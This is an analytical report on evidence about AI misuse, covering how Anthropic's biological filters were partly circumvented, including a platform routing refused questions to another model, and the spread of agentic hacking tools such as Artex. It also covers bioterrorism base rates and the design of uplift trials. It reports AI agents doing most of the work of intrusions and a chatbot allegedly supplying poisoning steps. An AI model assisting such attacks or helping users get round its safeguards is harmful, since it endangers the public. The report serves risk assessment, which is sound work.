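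Anthropic's filters hindered some of the work in its biological cases, but not all of it. They limited one bird flu researcher to two of Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help. They also blocked a request for a grant application for work to make another virus more dangerous, but the platform behind the request began sending refused questions to a competitor's model and was back on Claude within days of a ban. Two toxin projects went ahead largely unhindered. This was by design, because the filters are meant to keep novices from making known weapons of mass harm, and the same research could lead to medicines. Anthropic concludes that it can safely offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to users it has vetted.

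Strict filters can't be the main reason biological attacks are so rare, because the attacks were just as rare before those filters existed. Anthropic gave its 2025 models looser safeguards because it had tested the models and found them well short of being able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. The stricter filters may have prevented a rise in attacks since then, but only if somebody with the means to carry out an attack would otherwise have used a Claude model to prepare it.

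## The delay between a new capability and its criminal use

A low misuse count may only mean that attackers haven't yet adopted a new capability. This delay, called the diffusion lag, lasted about a year for network attacks carried out with AI agents, the best-documented case.

### Where the time goes

The lag has five main parts. A developer has to release the model, open-weight models have to catch up with it, someone has to package the capability into a tool that needs little skill, and criminals have to learn to use that tool. Finally, defenders have to notice and disclose the attacks, which affects when the harm is recorded but not when it occurs.

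| Part of the delay | Best available estimate |
|---|---|
| Release | A few weeks for GPT-5.6 Sol; still continuing for Anthropic's Mythos models |
| Catch-up by open-weight models | Four to eight months |
| Packaging into an easy tool | Nine months or less in one case |
| Learning by criminals | A few weeks in one case |
| Detection and disclosure | Four weeks for one victim; about three months for the first FBI alert on one tool |

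The figure for open-weight models comes from the AI Security Institute, which used other organisations' data about models released up to October 2025. Kimi K3 was well behind the leading models at hacking in July 2026, so the gap may be wider there. Each of the other estimates is based on one or two cases.

Packaging a model in supporting software can improve its results as well as make it easier to use. The AI Security Institute reported that in late 2024 the best supporting software raised success rates on a set of programming tasks by almost 40 per cent, compared with the best model running on basic software.

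The lag is shorter than the sum of its five parts because some of them overlap. If open-weight models take six months to catch up and packaging takes nine, attackers who need both may wait nine months rather than 15. Attackers can also skip a part. A thief with a stolen API key doesn't need an open-weight model, and a skilled group can build its own tools.

### From one espionage campaign to many attackers

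In November 2025 Anthropic described an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators chose the targets and approved the main decisions, while Claude looked for weaknesses, broke in and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work.

Security researchers raised several objections to Anthropic's account of the campaign. Anthropic had published no technical traces, such as network addresses, that other defenders could use to check the account, and only Anthropic could measure AI's share of the work. The attackers had relied mostly on ordinary hacking tools and had broken into only a few of about 30 targets. Claude had sometimes invented results, including passwords that didn't work. These were good reasons to doubt that the campaign was very effective, but weaker reasons to expect that nobody would copy it, because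 ordinary hacking tools are easy to obtain.

By September 2026, Anthropic had found that every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals, worked in the same way. In most of the hacking operations it described, AI agents carried out or coordinated the attack, and people set the targets and reviewed what the agents stole. Anthropic concluded that an attack's sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind it.

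Some of the cases show how much a few people could delegate to AI agents. Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters used agents for nearly all the work of taking more than 2,100 sets of access tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. These tokens let software into an account without a password. A Russian-speaking spy had agents monitor whether security products detected the operation's malware and rewrite it until it went undetected. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes how Chinese undergraduates ran an automated search that found more than a dozen possible new software flaws in a month.

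These selected cases are evidence that many kinds of attacker had used the method, but not that most attackers had. Anthropic published them up to nine months after they happened.

Anthropic's two reports came ten months apart. The interval is about a year if measured from mid-September 2025, when Anthropic first detected the espionage campaign. Neither figure measures the delay from a laboratory test to criminal use, because both intervals begin with a real attack by a group that probably had more skill and money than most criminals.

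### Artex

Free software helped other attackers copy the method. Anthropic notes that public frameworks such as PentAGI reproduce much of what the 2025 group had built. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, reports that a Chinese security engineer released another framework, Artex, in August 2026. Artex can connect to any language model. A user describes a goal in words, and AI agents turn it into commands and run them.

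The FBI's alert of 13 November, reproduced in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), dates malicious use of Artex to August at the latest. Criminals therefore needed at most a few weeks to learn it, while the FBI's public warning came two and a half to three and a half months after the release. In some attacks, the intruders gained privileged access within three hours of choosing a target. In one campaign, against South Korean financial institutions, they took personal information about some 67,000 people. In another, they used a breach of the backup company ConnectWise to try to sign in to more than 2,250 of its customers' systems.

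Attackers using Artex did not need the strongest models. The FBI found that the installations they controlled mostly ran on Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's inexpensive Flash family. Greig reports that these models offered a good balance of ability and cost, and showed no observable guardrails when a user presented the work as security testing. The number of attacks may therefore depend more on when cheap models become good enough than on when the best model passes a test.

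The developer acknowledged the abuse on 8 October, denied responsibility and eventually took Artex down, but other people had already copied it. ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 Artex control panels visible on the internet between June and late November. About 90 per cent first appeared after the takedown, so removing the original did not stop Artex from spreading. Some of the panels belonged to researchers and legitimate security teams, so the total is not a count of attackers.

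The European Commission detected an attack on 22 October and confirmed it internally four days later, according to Xinhua's *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack in October* (2026). It confirmed the attack publicly on 19 November, after POLITICO had reported it. The Commission said the attackers had used a publicly available AI tool but didn't name it. Martin's *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (2026) reports that POLITICO identified the tool as Artex. The attack reportedly disrupted staff systems such as payroll for more than ten days. Deccan Chronicle's *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (2026) notes that the EU had never before reported an attack involving an AI tool. A count of public cases on 18 November would have missed this attack, nearly four weeks after the Commission detected it.

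Attention to Artex also made people more likely to attribute incidents to it by mistake. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) describes a series of American outages around the time of the FBI's alert, including a nationwide halt to flights and problems at large banks. Officials did not link any of them to Artex.

### Google's and the NCSC's assessments

According to Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), the company's threat analysts noted in September 2026 that the more advanced attackers were beginning to move from basic prompts to agents. About two months later, on 16 November, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) announced that this activity had crossed "a significant threshold".

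Google's researchers found one of the company's main examples, a system called exploit_agent, on an exposed server. The system examined software updates to work out which flaws they fixed, then wrote attacks on computers that had not yet installed them. Matthews (2026) reports in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* that the server also held data stolen from victims, but Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had breached. Other attackers used a framework called Cairn in intrusions targeting the American aerospace sector and others, and a tool based on PentAGI to scan organisations across Asia.

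Google said that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived", but its formal assessment was more modest. It placed the threat at a stage where AI carries out several parts of an attack with at least one human operator involved (Mancini, 2026, *Google: ‘The era of autonomous attacks has arrived’*). Google also used the announcement to promote its own AI defences, which is a reason to discount the slogan, but Britain's NCSC reached a similar view of what attackers were doing.

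Martin reports that on 24 November, when the NCSC described the "marked rise" in attacks, it said agentic frameworks had four advantages over human attackers working without them. The frameworks work faster, search exhaustively, learn immediately from failures and cost little to run at scale. The NCSC said costs fell largely because attackers could combine widely available frameworks with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

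Attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and the hacking tools the agents ran gave attackers nothing they could not already get. The NCSC still called the overall effect "an uplift in capability". Both can be true because a thorough search can succeed where a partial one fails. Suppose a company has 500 systems connected to the internet, one of which has an exposed password. A person who checks 20 at random has a 4 per cent chance of finding it, while an agent that checks all 500 should find it.

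Thorough searching also sets off alarms. The NCSC considers the current frameworks easy to detect, though it warns that later ones may be stealthier. Detection helps only if somebody responds in time, and the FBI found that Artex can move too fast for defenders. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* that some of the British attacks caused downtime and others gave intruders access they could use later.

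### Trial results that describe old models

Delay can also affect laboratory findings. While researchers choose models, recruit participants, run the trial and analyse the results, developers release better models. A finding of no uplift may therefore be correct for the models tested but not apply to the newer ones that attackers already use.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, the newest models in RAND's hacking trial, came out in August 2025. The trial ended five months later, in January 2026, and the NCSC saw attacks begin to rise that September, 13 months after the models came out.

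AISI's two estimates of the doubling time for hacking tasks, eight months and later 4.7 months, give a rough idea of how much models could improve in that time. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every *d* months, then after *m* months it has grown by a factor of

> 2^(m/d)

| Age of the trial's newest models | Growth if task length doubles every 8 months | Growth if it doubles every 4.7 months |
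|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 1.5 times | 2.1 times |
| 13 months | 3.1 times | 6.8 times |

People also used the models differently, because Artex runs the commands that RAND's participants had to run themselves. Repeating the trial with a newer chatbot would not have measured the effect of that change. RAND's later test of agents was a better guide and was cheap enough to repeat for each new model.

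Attackers often use older models too, which partly offsets the fact that a trial's models become outdated. If open-weight models took four to eight months to catch up with the trial's newest models, they would have done so between December 2025 and April 2026. For criminals limited to open-weight chatbots, the results may have been roughly current when the trial ended.

A newer model may help people even if an older one did not, so null results go out of date faster than positive ones. If an older model clearly helped people, a newer one probably will too, unless the developer has added stronger safeguards or defenders have fixed the weaknesses involved.

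### Slow starts and low ceilings

New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve. Use grows slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off as most of the people who want the technology have adopted it. A common formula for this is the logistic curve:

> N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here *N(t)* is the number of AI-assisted attacks per month at time *t*, *K* is the ceiling, *r* is the early growth rate and *t₀* is the time at which attacks reach half the ceiling. Well before *t₀*, the curve is almost the same as simple exponential growth:

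> N(t) ≈ K × e^(−r t₀) × e^(rt)

Early counts can show how fast attacks are growing, but they can't separate the ceiling (*K*) from the time when attacks reach half of it (*t₀*). Doubling the ceiling and moving the halfway point one doubling time later would leave the early counts almost unchanged.

Suppose two kinds of attack both start at 10 a month and at first double about every two months. One will level off at 200 a month and the other at 20,000. The public learns of one attack in ten.

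| Month | Attacks, ceiling of 200 | Attacks, ceiling of 20,000 | Public cases, ceiling of 200 | Public cases, ceiling of 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 19 | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 35 | 40 | 3 | 4 |
| 6 | 59 | 80 | 6 | 8 |
| 12 | 154 | 620 | 15 | 62 |
| 18 | 193 | 4,078 | 19 | 408 |

After six months, the expected numbers of public cases for the two kinds of attack are 6 and 8, a difference that chance could easily hide or reverse. Yet one kind has reached 30 per cent of its ceiling and the other only 0.4 per cent. The difference between them is obvious after a year, when attacks of the second kind are four times as common.

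Real adoption is less regular than this. A tool like Artex can suddenly increase the number of attacks, and better models can raise the level at which attacks eventually plateau. Both make early counts even less useful for predicting that level.

### Delayed or overstated?

Britain's steady rate of serious cyber incidents in early 2026 was a poor test of whether warnings about AI hacking were overstated. The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) reports that the country was handling four nationally significant incidents a week, a rate that had stayed roughly steady since October 2025. Four a week makes 104 in half a year, and a total of that size can easily vary by 20 through chance alone. AI could therefore have added 15 serious attacks in six months without a noticeable change in the rate.

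In June 2026 the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes Britain and the United States, warned that AI could transform hacking within months. On 22 September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had since issued fixes at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. The NCSC later dated the rise in attacks to September.

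Evidence about the obstacles to wider use and about attackers' results with agents could have distinguished the two explanations better than a count of attacks. If the warnings were right but early, the obstacles should have been disappearing, and the few attackers who already used agents should have been getting results. If the warnings were overstated, attackers who tried agents should have done no better than before and gone back to their old methods.

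The public evidence on these points was mixed. Open-weight models were catching up, and by April 2026 RAND's agents could solve the challenges that people using chatbots had failed. But criminals on open forums still reported little profit from AI. The most useful evidence was in Anthropic's logs, which recorded successful attacks by several kinds of attacker from December 2025 onwards. Anthropic did not publish most of those cases until September.

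Forecasters correctly predicted that AI would help attackers, but they may have expected this to happen later than it did. In an earlier assessment of the period to 2027, the NCSC considered it highly likely that AI tools would enable more state and non-state attackers to break into networks. In June 2026, Computer Weekly reported, the NCSC expected attackers to use AI against known flaws in old technology "at scale" across critical infrastructure by 2028. By November it was already describing AI attacks on familiar weaknesses in several sectors, though it did not say they had reached that scale in infrastructure.

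For hacking, the events of autumn 2026 show that the gap between laboratory findings and observed misuse was a delay. Attackers adopted AI agents widely once cheap models and free tools were available. The rise in recorded AI attacks may be exaggerated, because attacks that use Artex are unusually easy to recognise. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) notes that Artex's traffic and file names may contain the word "artex". But the firms that Reuters surveyed also reported a sharp increase in breaches of every kind, which better recognition of AI can't explain.

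The size of the harm is still unknown. The FBI's December notice describes a broader shift to largely automated attacks, of which Artex is one example, but gives no number of incidents. The stronger prediction, that criminals would routinely use AI to find new flaws, is also unresolved. The NCSC saw only familiar weaknesses, while the undergraduates in Anthropic's case appear to have found new ones.

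Another such delay may already have begun. On 1 December, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) urged organisations to reassess their risk after two OpenAI models solved AISI's hardest simulated network. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) also describes this result. If open-weight models stay no more than eight months behind, criminals could download a comparable model by about August 2027.

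The hacking case is weaker evidence about fraud and biology. Some fraudsters are adopting agents, and Greig reports that Amazon found a group using Artex with live deepfakes to get past identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges. But criminals have used AI in fraud since at least 2023, so a delay in getting the technology is a less convincing explanation for fraud. In biology, attackers can download models and software as easily as hackers can, but they still need materials and a laboratory. Anyone who argues that biological misuse is only delayed therefore needs to identify which obstacle is about to disappear, such as the need for skilled laboratory work, and what evidence would show that it had.

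## What few or no attacks can tell us

Biological attacks may be rare mainly because few people want to carry them out. If so, even a large uplift would add few attacks, and many years could pass without an attack whether or not AI helps attackers.

### How often biological attacks happen

START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, keeps the most detailed public count. Its main database covers ideologically motivated use of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons by anyone other than a state. START's *Profiles of Incidents Involving CBRN and Non-state Actors (POICN) Database*, which describes an earlier version of the database, explains that an "incident" can be an attack, a failed attempt, a plot or only the beginnings of a plot.

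*Global Chemical, Biological, Radiological, & Nuclear Data Suite & Portal* (Binder, 2025) reports 593 events between 1990 and mid-2024. About 132 involved a biological agent, and 28 of those were attacks or attempted attacks. Since 2011 every biological attack has used a toxin, a poison made by a living thing, such as the ricin in castor beans. Toxins can kill, but they can't spread from person to person as a virus can.

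Other researchers have used different definitions and periods. *From pandemics to preparedness* cites a count of terrorist attacks, while *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites a broader count of bioterrorism incidents and notes that many such records include hoaxes and threats.

| What is counted | Period | Number | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological events, including plots (START) | 1990–2024 | about 132 | 3.8 |
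| Biological attacks and attempts (START) | 1990–2024 | 28 | 0.8 |
| Terrorist attacks with biological agents | 1970–2019 | 33 | 0.7 |
| Bioterrorism incidents | 1972–2014 | 42 | 1.0 |
| Bioterrorism incidents that killed anyone | 1972–2014 | 1 | 0.02 |

The one fatal incident in the last row was the 2001 anthrax letter attacks, which killed five Americans. The claims that biological attacks happen about once a year and that they almost never happen can therefore both be right.

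Events of all four kinds have become less common since about 2000, which the averages don't show, and no year since 2017 has had more than ten. All the attacks START recorded from 2021 onwards took place in Ukraine and Russia. The researchers used only public sources, so they will have missed plots that governments kept secret.

START keeps crimes without an ideological motive in a separate, newer database. It mostly covers 2014 to 2023 and contains nine biological attacks or attempts, roughly one a year, all with toxins. Neither database can show the effects of recent AI models. According to START's *Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Event Database Search*, the centre last updated the public version of the main database at the end of 2024, a few months before OpenAI released o3.

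### AI in recent cases

The clearest link between AI and a biological plot is a 2025 case in Gujarat, India, where police arrested a doctor they accused of trying to extract ricin for an attack on behalf of Islamic State. A lead investigator told The New York Times that the doctor had asked ChatGPT and Google's AI search for advice (*AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons*, in The Star, 2026).

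*From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) gives more detail from a security company's assessment. The doctor had allegedly turned his flat into a laboratory and planned to poison water supplies and food at temples. He used ordinary search engines and at least one chatbot to look for chemicals and suppliers, but had not managed to isolate any ricin when police stopped him.

This is good evidence that a suspected terrorist used AI while trying to make a biological weapon, but it isn't evidence of uplift. OpenAI said that he had looked for information already available online. Alexe also cites a count of more than 40 ricin plots and incidents since the late 1970s, none of which caused mass casualties, because the perpetrators generally made crude, very impure preparations. The doctor had not made even a crude preparation.

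KNST AM 790's *Man Sues OpenAI Alleging ChatGPT Helped Wife Form Plot To Poison Him* (2026) reports another case, in which a man in Charlotte, North Carolina, alleges in a lawsuit that the chatbot gave his estranged wife step-by-step details for poisoning him. It also reports that police have investigated. The plants allegedly involved were oleander and castor, according to NewsFlix's *Oleander, Rizinus* (2026). Even if a court accepts these allegations, the case would be an attempt on one person's life rather than terrorism.

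AI may also have played a part in cases where nobody has looked for it. *Ohio man charged for possessing dangerous biological weapon, ricin* (Phillips, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a federal grand jury indicted a man for possessing ricin. Prosecutors can prove possession without establishing whether he consulted a chatbot.

Terrorists have used AI more often for conventional attacks. *Tell me how to make a bomb* (2026), from ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, identifies at least eleven extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), one member of a cell of medical professionals asked a commercial chatbot for help with explosives in a plot that killed eleven people. The cell built a bomb, even though people with medical training might seem unusually likely to choose a biological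 weapon.

### Anthropic's five cases

In the five biological cases that Anthropic published in September 2026, the users were working scientists studying chikungunya, bird flu, poxviruses, venoms and toxins. Several were on state-supported projects. Anthropic does not claim that any of the users meant harm.

Anthropic takes the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers in countries of concern regularly get around its access controls to do work with both peaceful and military uses. It says they are not evidence "of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude". In 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

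These cases can't be added to START's count, which leaves out states. An absence of attacks is also very weak evidence about whether a state has a weapons programme, because a government can develop a weapon for years without using it. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet programme that employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed their work was basic or defensive science. Someone who counted only attacks would have missed the programme, and even if its researchers had used a chatbot, someone reading their requests might not have recognised its purpose.

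### What three quiet years show

Suppose serious biological attacks happen on average once every 20 years without AI, or 0.05 times a year. That is a round number between START's rate for all attacks and the rate for fatal ones. Suppose also that AI triples attackers' chance of success and nothing else changes, so that the rate rises to 0.15 a year. If attacks occur independently at a steady average rate, then

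> chance of no attacks = e^(−attacks per year × years)

The chance of no attacks over three years is 0.86 if AI has no effect and 0.64 if AI tripled the rate. Dividing the first by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 1.35, which measures how strongly the result favours "no effect" over "AI tripled the rate". A ratio of 1 would mean that the quiet years were no evidence either way. With a ratio of 1.35, someone who first thought the two explanations equally likely should now give "no effect" a 57 per cent chance and "AI tripled the rate" 43 per cent.

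The shift is small because three quiet years are the most likely result either way. Tripling sounds like a lot, but here it means 0.45 expected attacks in three years instead of 0.15, and neither number is close to one. The general formula is

> likelihood ratio after a quiet period = e^(extra attacks per year × years)

A higher attack rate makes a period without attacks less likely, and how much less depends only on the absolute increase in the rate. A very large relative increase in a very small rate leaves years without attacks almost as likely as before.

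| Attacks per year without AI | With AI | Likelihood ratio after three quiet years | Quiet years needed for a ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0015 | 0.01 | 1.03 | about 270 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 (double) | 1.16 | 46 |
| 0.05 | 0.15 (triple) | 1.35 | 23 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 (tenfold) | 3.9 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 2.4 (triple) | 122 | 1.4 |

The first row uses Righetti's two estimates of the yearly chance that an individual or small group starts an epidemic. Nobody could test the difference between them by waiting. The last row uses START's long-run average for biological attacks of any size. At that rate, a year or two without an attack would be strong evidence against a tripling. But most attacks in such a count use toxins, so it would mostly test whether AI helps people carry out poisonings.

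Three years without a serious attack rule out only very high attack rates. If such attacks happened once a year on average, the chance of seeing none in three years would be only 5 per cent. Lower rates remain plausible, so if the earlier rate was one attack every 20 years, three years without one rule out only increases of roughly twentyfold or more.

The real evidence is weaker than this calculation suggests. Models have done well on difficult virology questions only since about 2025, and an attacker who began a project then might still be working on it. Nobody knows the starting rate either. If it was 0.01 attacks a year and AI tripled it to 0.03, the chance of three years without an attack would be 0.91, higher than the 0.86 calculated for a rate of 0.05 with no help from AI. A period without attacks may therefore mean only that biological attacks were rarer than people thought.

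A single attack wouldn't settle the matter either. Exactly one attack in three years would be about 2.2 times as likely if AI had tripled the rate from 0.05 attacks a year as it would be if AI had no effect. That is stronger evidence than three years without an attack, but it is not the proof many people would take it for.

### Why fraud is easier to judge

Fraud happens so often that chance hardly affects the totals. The FBI received about a million complaints of online crime in 2025, most of them about fraud or attempted fraud, and there must have been many millions more attempts that nobody reported. If complaints arose independently, chance would typically move a total of a million by about 1,000, or 0.1 per cent, while a 10 per cent increase would add 100,000.

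A flat count would be evidence against a large effect from AI. Complaints rose by 27 per cent between 2020 and 2025, so AI can't have tripled them unless they would otherwise have fallen by more than half. A smaller effect is harder to rule out, because people's habits, the economy and willingness to complain also change from year to year. More data would reduce the effect of chance, but it wouldn't separate AI from these other causes.

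Chance is the main obstacle to judging AI's effect from the number of biological attacks. Even with perfect records and no other causes to rule out, a researcher would need to wait decades to tell whether AI had changed the rate.

### Whether AI changes what people want to do

So far the calculation has assumed that AI helps people who already intend to attack. It might also change how many people try.

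Some would-be attackers choose a weapon partly by how feasible it looks. Binder found 32 cases in which plotters themselves abandoned a plan to use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and in 12 of them the plotters went on to plan a conventional attack. In 2016, a couple living in Britain switched from ricin to a bomb. A chatbot that made ricin seem easier might have kept them on their first plan, even if its information was wrong, because false confidence can also lead to an attempt.

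If AI doubled the number of attempts and tripled their success rate, successful attacks would become six times as common. If that raised the rate from 0.05 to 0.3 a year, there would still be a 41% chance of three years without a successful attack.

Alexe goes further, concluding that AI "is reshaping how intent is formed". Her evidence is mostly about how people do research and hide their preparations. The Indian doctor allegedly had a handler in an Islamic State affiliate, so he doesn't seem to have been persuaded by a chatbot. None of the biological cases described here shows AI creating the wish to attack, though ICCT cites research suggesting that chatbots' design can reinforce radicalisation, which makes Alexe's conclusion plausible.

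AI could also draw people away from biological weapons. Broekaret and Clarke, who study how terrorists adopt technology, describe a theory that extremists prefer tools that are cheap, simple, easy to hide and available off the shelf. Bombs and drones fit that description much better than viruses. If AI makes every method easier, extremists may still prefer the simple ones.

The best field evidence, Antonia Juelich's interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram, is consistent with this. Juelich, who interviewed some of them several times, found both main factions using AI for weapons, planning and reviews of their operations, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. Some interviewees said that the group had previously considered mass-casualty weapons. Yet its use of AI has remained conventional, as Juelich notes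 in The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. She regards the group's enthusiasm for AI, combined with its past interest in such weapons, as a warning. The case also suggests that access to a chatbot isn't enough to make a violent group pursue biological weapons.

Expertise may matter less than motive in smaller crimes. START's records include 12 people whose plots each killed at least five victims, for a total of 203 deaths. All 12 had criminal rather than ideological motives, and only one is known to have had an advanced education. People like this evidently didn't need AI, so the number of such attackers depends mostly on how many people want to kill.

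### Learning from plots that fail

Failed plots are more common than attacks, so a change can show up in them sooner. In START's main database, biological events that never became attacks outnumber attacks by nearly four to one. Binder suggests that failed and abandoned plots may also reveal more about terrorists' capabilities than successful attacks do.

Suppose police normally uncover one biological plot a year. Over three years they should uncover three if AI has no effect, and nine if AI triples the number of plots. Uncovering exactly three is about 15 times as likely if AI has no effect as if it triples the number. The same ratio for three years without a serious attack was only 1.35.

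Counting plots can reveal uplift only if AI leads more people to try. If it just makes the same people more competent, the number of plots won't change, so investigators need to record whether the plotters in each case obtained the material, produced the agent, purified it and found a way to spread it. Given how the earlier ricin plots went, a series of beginners with chatbots who all produced a pure toxin would be strong evidence of uplift, while a series who failed in the same ways as their predecessors would be evidence against it.

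Changes in policing could still make trends in plots misleading. Chatbot conversations leave records that reading a library book doesn't, so AI may make plotters easier to catch. Plots would then appear more numerous, and less advanced because police stopped them earlier.

### Has the risk been overstated?

People who think so can point to a long history of warnings. An article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point recalls that US Vice President Dick Cheney travelled with a full biohazard suit after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The article suggests that officials who knew the history of chemical and biological weapons might have been more sceptical. Even Aum Shinrikyo, which had scientists and money, killed only 13 people with sarin on the Tokyo subway.

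This history is good evidence that the starting rate is low. It is also strong evidence against forecasts of frequent attacks. A forecaster who said in 2023 that AI would soon cause one serious biological attack a year was almost certainly wrong. But the history provides very little evidence against a forecast like Righetti's, in which the yearly chance of an epidemic rises to 1 per cent.

Others think it is dangerous to wait for attacks before drawing conclusions. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* ranks real incidents and near misses as the best evidence, above even laboratory trials, but warns that gaining certainty this way could be catastrophic. Wrongly declaring a model safe would do far more harm than wrongly declaring it dangerous. If an epidemic would kill a million people, raising its yearly chance from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent adds 8,500 expected deaths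 a year, even though almost every year would pass without an epidemic.

That is a reason to take precautions against a small risk, but it doesn't show how large the risk is. The absence of attacks doesn't show this either. If years without attacks provide almost no evidence about the risk, they don't support the view that AI has made an attack more likely.

A more awkward problem for this second position is that its supporters can explain away almost any result. SecureBio argues that a model that does badly on a well-run test can be ruled out as a danger. Such a result could once have counted against the warnings, but the leading models now do well on many of these tests. If a laboratory trial finds no effect, the participants may have been the wrong people or the design too weak to detect one. If an attack happens, SecureBio expects that it will be hard to prove AI made the difference, because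 the first attackers will probably be people who were almost capable already. Each of these points is reasonable, but for someone who accepts them all, there may be no evidence left that could lower their estimate.

Both sides should say in advance what evidence would change their minds. Someone worried about AI uplift could name a result from a large trial of current models, with both trained participants and novices, that would make them less worried, and say how far they expect AI-assisted plotters to get by 2030. Sceptics should commit too, because otherwise they could keep citing the absence of attacks until one happens. Evidence short of an attack does change some people's estimates. Many forecasters revised theirs when Parry and colleagues told them the result of Active Site's trial.

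## How to read an uplift result

Predicting harm from an uplift result also requires evidence about who would use AI for the task outside a trial and what would happen if they did.

### Where a trial fits among other evidence

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) divides the study of misuse into three stages. Plausibility is whether an AI system can do the harmful thing even once, which testers usually investigate by red-teaming. Performance is how well the system does it, at what cost, and whether it beats other methods. Observed use is whether people use AI to do it in practice, which researchers learn from companies' monitoring, investigations and incident databases.

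Uplift studies measure performance, and cases of real misuse can suggest what to test next. At the plausibility stage, a failed test may only mean that the testers missed an ability the model has, so Goldstein and Sastry suggest a safety margin. If a model falls just short and the usual improvements after training could close the gap, testers should treat the misuse as plausible.

SecureBio ranks evidence about biological risk, placing tests of models below laboratory trials but above purely theoretical arguments. Stronger evidence also costs more. Developing a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, while a trial with enough participants costs millions.

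This ranking is useful for judging whether AI can help someone make a weapon, but less useful for predicting attacks, which also depend on how many people want to carry one out.

### Trials of a changing product

Randomised trials became standard in medicine, where a drug normally stays the same throughout the trial. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners in July and August 2025 and found that AI strains several assumptions behind such trials.

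| What a trial assumes | What can go wrong with AI | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The treatment stays the same | The developer changes the model or its filters, often without notice | The developer keeps a fixed version available |
| The control group goes without it | People secretly use a chatbot or pick up tips from those who have one | Restricted laptops, and an amnesty for people who admit using AI |
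| Expectations don't affect the result | Everyone knows whether they have AI | Judges who don't know who used it, which solves only part of the problem |
| Participants resemble the users of interest | People become better at using AI within months | Measuring participants' skill or training them first |
| The comparison stays relevant | Ordinary software acquires AI features | Stating exactly which tools the control group had |

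One practitioner preparing a cybersecurity study noticed that a model had begun to refuse many more requests, although its name had not changed. If such a change reaches all participants at once during a study, the comparison between groups can still be fair, but the result reflects a mixture of two versions of the model. If it reaches only some participants, it can bias the comparison.

If people in the control group secretly use AI, the measured uplift will usually be too low. Suppose 10 per cent of people succeed without AI and 30 per cent succeed with it. If a quarter of the control group use AI, 15 per cent of that group will succeed, and the measured uplift will be 15 percentage points instead of 20.

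Another practitioner complained that people confuse how well users can use a model now with how well they will use it after several years of practice. A trial measures the first, but a company deciding whether to release the model may need to know the second. Because of commercial or security concerns, the practitioners did not expect to publish three of the 16 studies discussed in the interviews, so the public record may be unrepresentative.

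When a result isn't statistically significant, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence tests, in which researchers name the smallest effect that would worry them and check whether the data rule it out. Active Site's laboratory trial would pass such a test if the limit were a gain of 10 percentage points but not if it were 5, a difference that is lost when the result is reported only as "no significant uplift".

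### Whether attackers would bother

*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) argues that hacking tests identify dangerous capabilities but don't show how often attackers would use them or how much damage would result. Attackers are more likely to adopt AI if it cuts costs, lets them reach more victims, takes little skill or helps them avoid detection. The damage depends on who adopts AI and whether it makes new kinds of attack possible.

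Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote 100 requests for help with routine hacking tasks and put them to three models from 2024. The models complied with 90 to 99 per cent of the requests and answered 33 to 55 per cent correctly. The researchers still rated the risk as only moderate, because users had to know what to ask and the answers mainly sped up known techniques.

That rating is now out of date, since attackers use agents that carry out the work themselves. But Lukošiūtė and Swanda had also written that the risk would increase considerably if open-source tools for automating attacks became available, which happened with Artex and similar frameworks. The researchers' method therefore identified the development that would change their rating, which a benchmark score alone would not have done.

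A test can also measure the wrong skill. Researchers usually score AI-written scam emails on how convincing they are. Cormac Herley has argued that some scammers make their emails implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. For those scammers, a more convincing email could be worse. The argument applies to mass scams that take a lot of work after the first reply, and much less to phishing aimed at one person.

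One objection to Lukošiūtė and Swanda's approach is that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will become dangerous, so researchers should test widely and use the results as an early warning. Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that their framework is incomplete but reply that researchers can't study everything and need some way to choose. The two positions are compatible if researchers run cheap tests widely and save expensive trials for the abilities that attackers seem likely to adopt.

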